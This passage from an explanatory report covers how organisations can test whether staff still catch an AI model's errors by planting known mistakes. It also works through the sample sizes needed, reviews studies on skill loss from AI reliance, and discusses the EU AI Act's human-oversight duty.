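2. **Plant items with known AI errors.** Choose them at random from mistakes that the assistant really made on old files, and add some items that it got right. Tell staff that some items are tests, but not which ones, and withdraw the tests before anyone acts on them.
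3. **Track accuracy when the AI is wrong and when it is right.** Have other staff judge the same test items without the AI, for comparison.
4. **Repeat the test after each model change.** Treat new instructions or a new set of searchable documents as a model change too. Take the new planted errors from the new version's mistakes, since staff may never meet the old ones again.

Planted errors should be rare enough that they don't change how people work. If an assistant is normally wrong 5% of the time, one planted error for every 50 ordinary items raises that to about 7%. If a third of all items contained errors, staff would probably become more suspicious than usual, and the test would make them look better than they are.

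### How many planted items are enough?

The number depends on how large a fall the organisation wants to detect. In Shi and colleagues' study, people were right on about 37% of the AI's errors without help and 21% when they saw its candidate answers. To detect a fall of that size, each group needs roughly this many judgements:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.37 × 0.63 + 0.21 × 0.79] / (0.37 − 0.21)² ≈ 122

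About 125 planted errors, rounded up, would be enough if one group judges them with the AI's answer and another judges them without it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula also assumes that the planted items are a random sample of the AI's errors, that the two groups are equally able, and that every judgement is independent.

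Judgements by the same person usually aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. Suppose each person judges ten items and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1. The study then needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements as it would if they were independent, which means about 230 per group, from 23 or 24 people. If a panel of three decides each item by vote, as in Shi and colleagues' study, each panel decision counts as one judgement but needs three people.

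Without planted errors, an organisation whose AI is wrong 5% of the time would need about 2,500 ordinary items to collect 125 mistakes. A test with only 30 judgements in each group would miss a fall from 37% to 21% about seven times out of ten. A small office can combine its results over several months, but it should decide beforehand when to analyse them. Checking every month and acting on the first apparent fall would raise the false-alarm rate above the 5% assumed in the calculation.

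Comparing this year's assisted accuracy with last year's requires about 125 judgements from each year, but it is necessary because comparing people with and without the AI can hide a decline. If unaided accuracy also fell to 21%, the two groups would score the same and the AI would appear harmless, even though both had become worse at catching its errors.

### Later effects on skill

Two sets of experiments suggest how people's unaided accuracy might fall. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed these items with a GPT-4o chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without the chatbot.

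The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of that drop was on fake items. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of participants felt they were improving.

The 15-point fall isn't good evidence of lasting skill loss. Accuracy at the start of the session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, with a margin of error from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. People may therefore have been tired or temporarily dependent after using the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues suggest. No group did the sessions without AI, so boredom or harder items could also have contributed. The 21-point gain is probably too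 high, because the researchers had first removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) compared people with and without AI in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, on fractions and reading comprehension. In the reading experiment, one group had GPT-5 for five problems and the other worked alone, then both did three more problems without AI. The group that had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems and skipped 8%, while the other group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

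In the second experiment, on fractions, people who asked the AI for direct answers did worst and fell below their starting level. But they chose to use it that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The overall difference in skipping was not statistically significant in that experiment.

The people without AI had also just practised on five problems by themselves, so part of the gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The reading experiment shows that people can do worse and give up sooner immediately after losing an AI assistant, but it took about 13 minutes, so it does not show how long this lasts. Neither the fraction task nor the reading task required people to weigh conflicting documents.

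Knowing about the risk may not be enough to avoid it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that, in chess training, help on request can reduce practice and long-term improvement even when learners know it harms their learning. An organisation can build practice into the job, and the random sample of items that staff judge without the AI already provides some. Staff should judge those items at different times of day, because a sample taken only after hours of work with the assistant could make a temporary effect look permanent.

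### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The article also explicitly requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

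These rules do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI that grades students' exams would probably come under the first date and one built into a medical scanner under the second. The factory's purchasing assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

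Critics object that requiring a human overseer doesn't make the oversight work. Megalokonomou told Dolan that "putting a human in the loop is not enough on its own", and her experiment supports this. The teachers had the correct information, the authority to change the grade and a low opinion of the AI, yet they left much of its error uncorrected. Dissanayake and colleagues make a similar point about programmers, who can be formally responsible for code without understanding it well enough to judge it.

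*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing only its finished output. They would have to supervise the agent while it works, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The duty could still help. A reviewer with a legal right to override the system is in a better position than one whose manager expects automatic approval, and an employer with a legal duty has a reason to pay for training and review time. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could appoint a reviewer, warn them about automation bias and never find out whether they notice any mistakes. Results from planted errors would let both the organisation and a regulator check.
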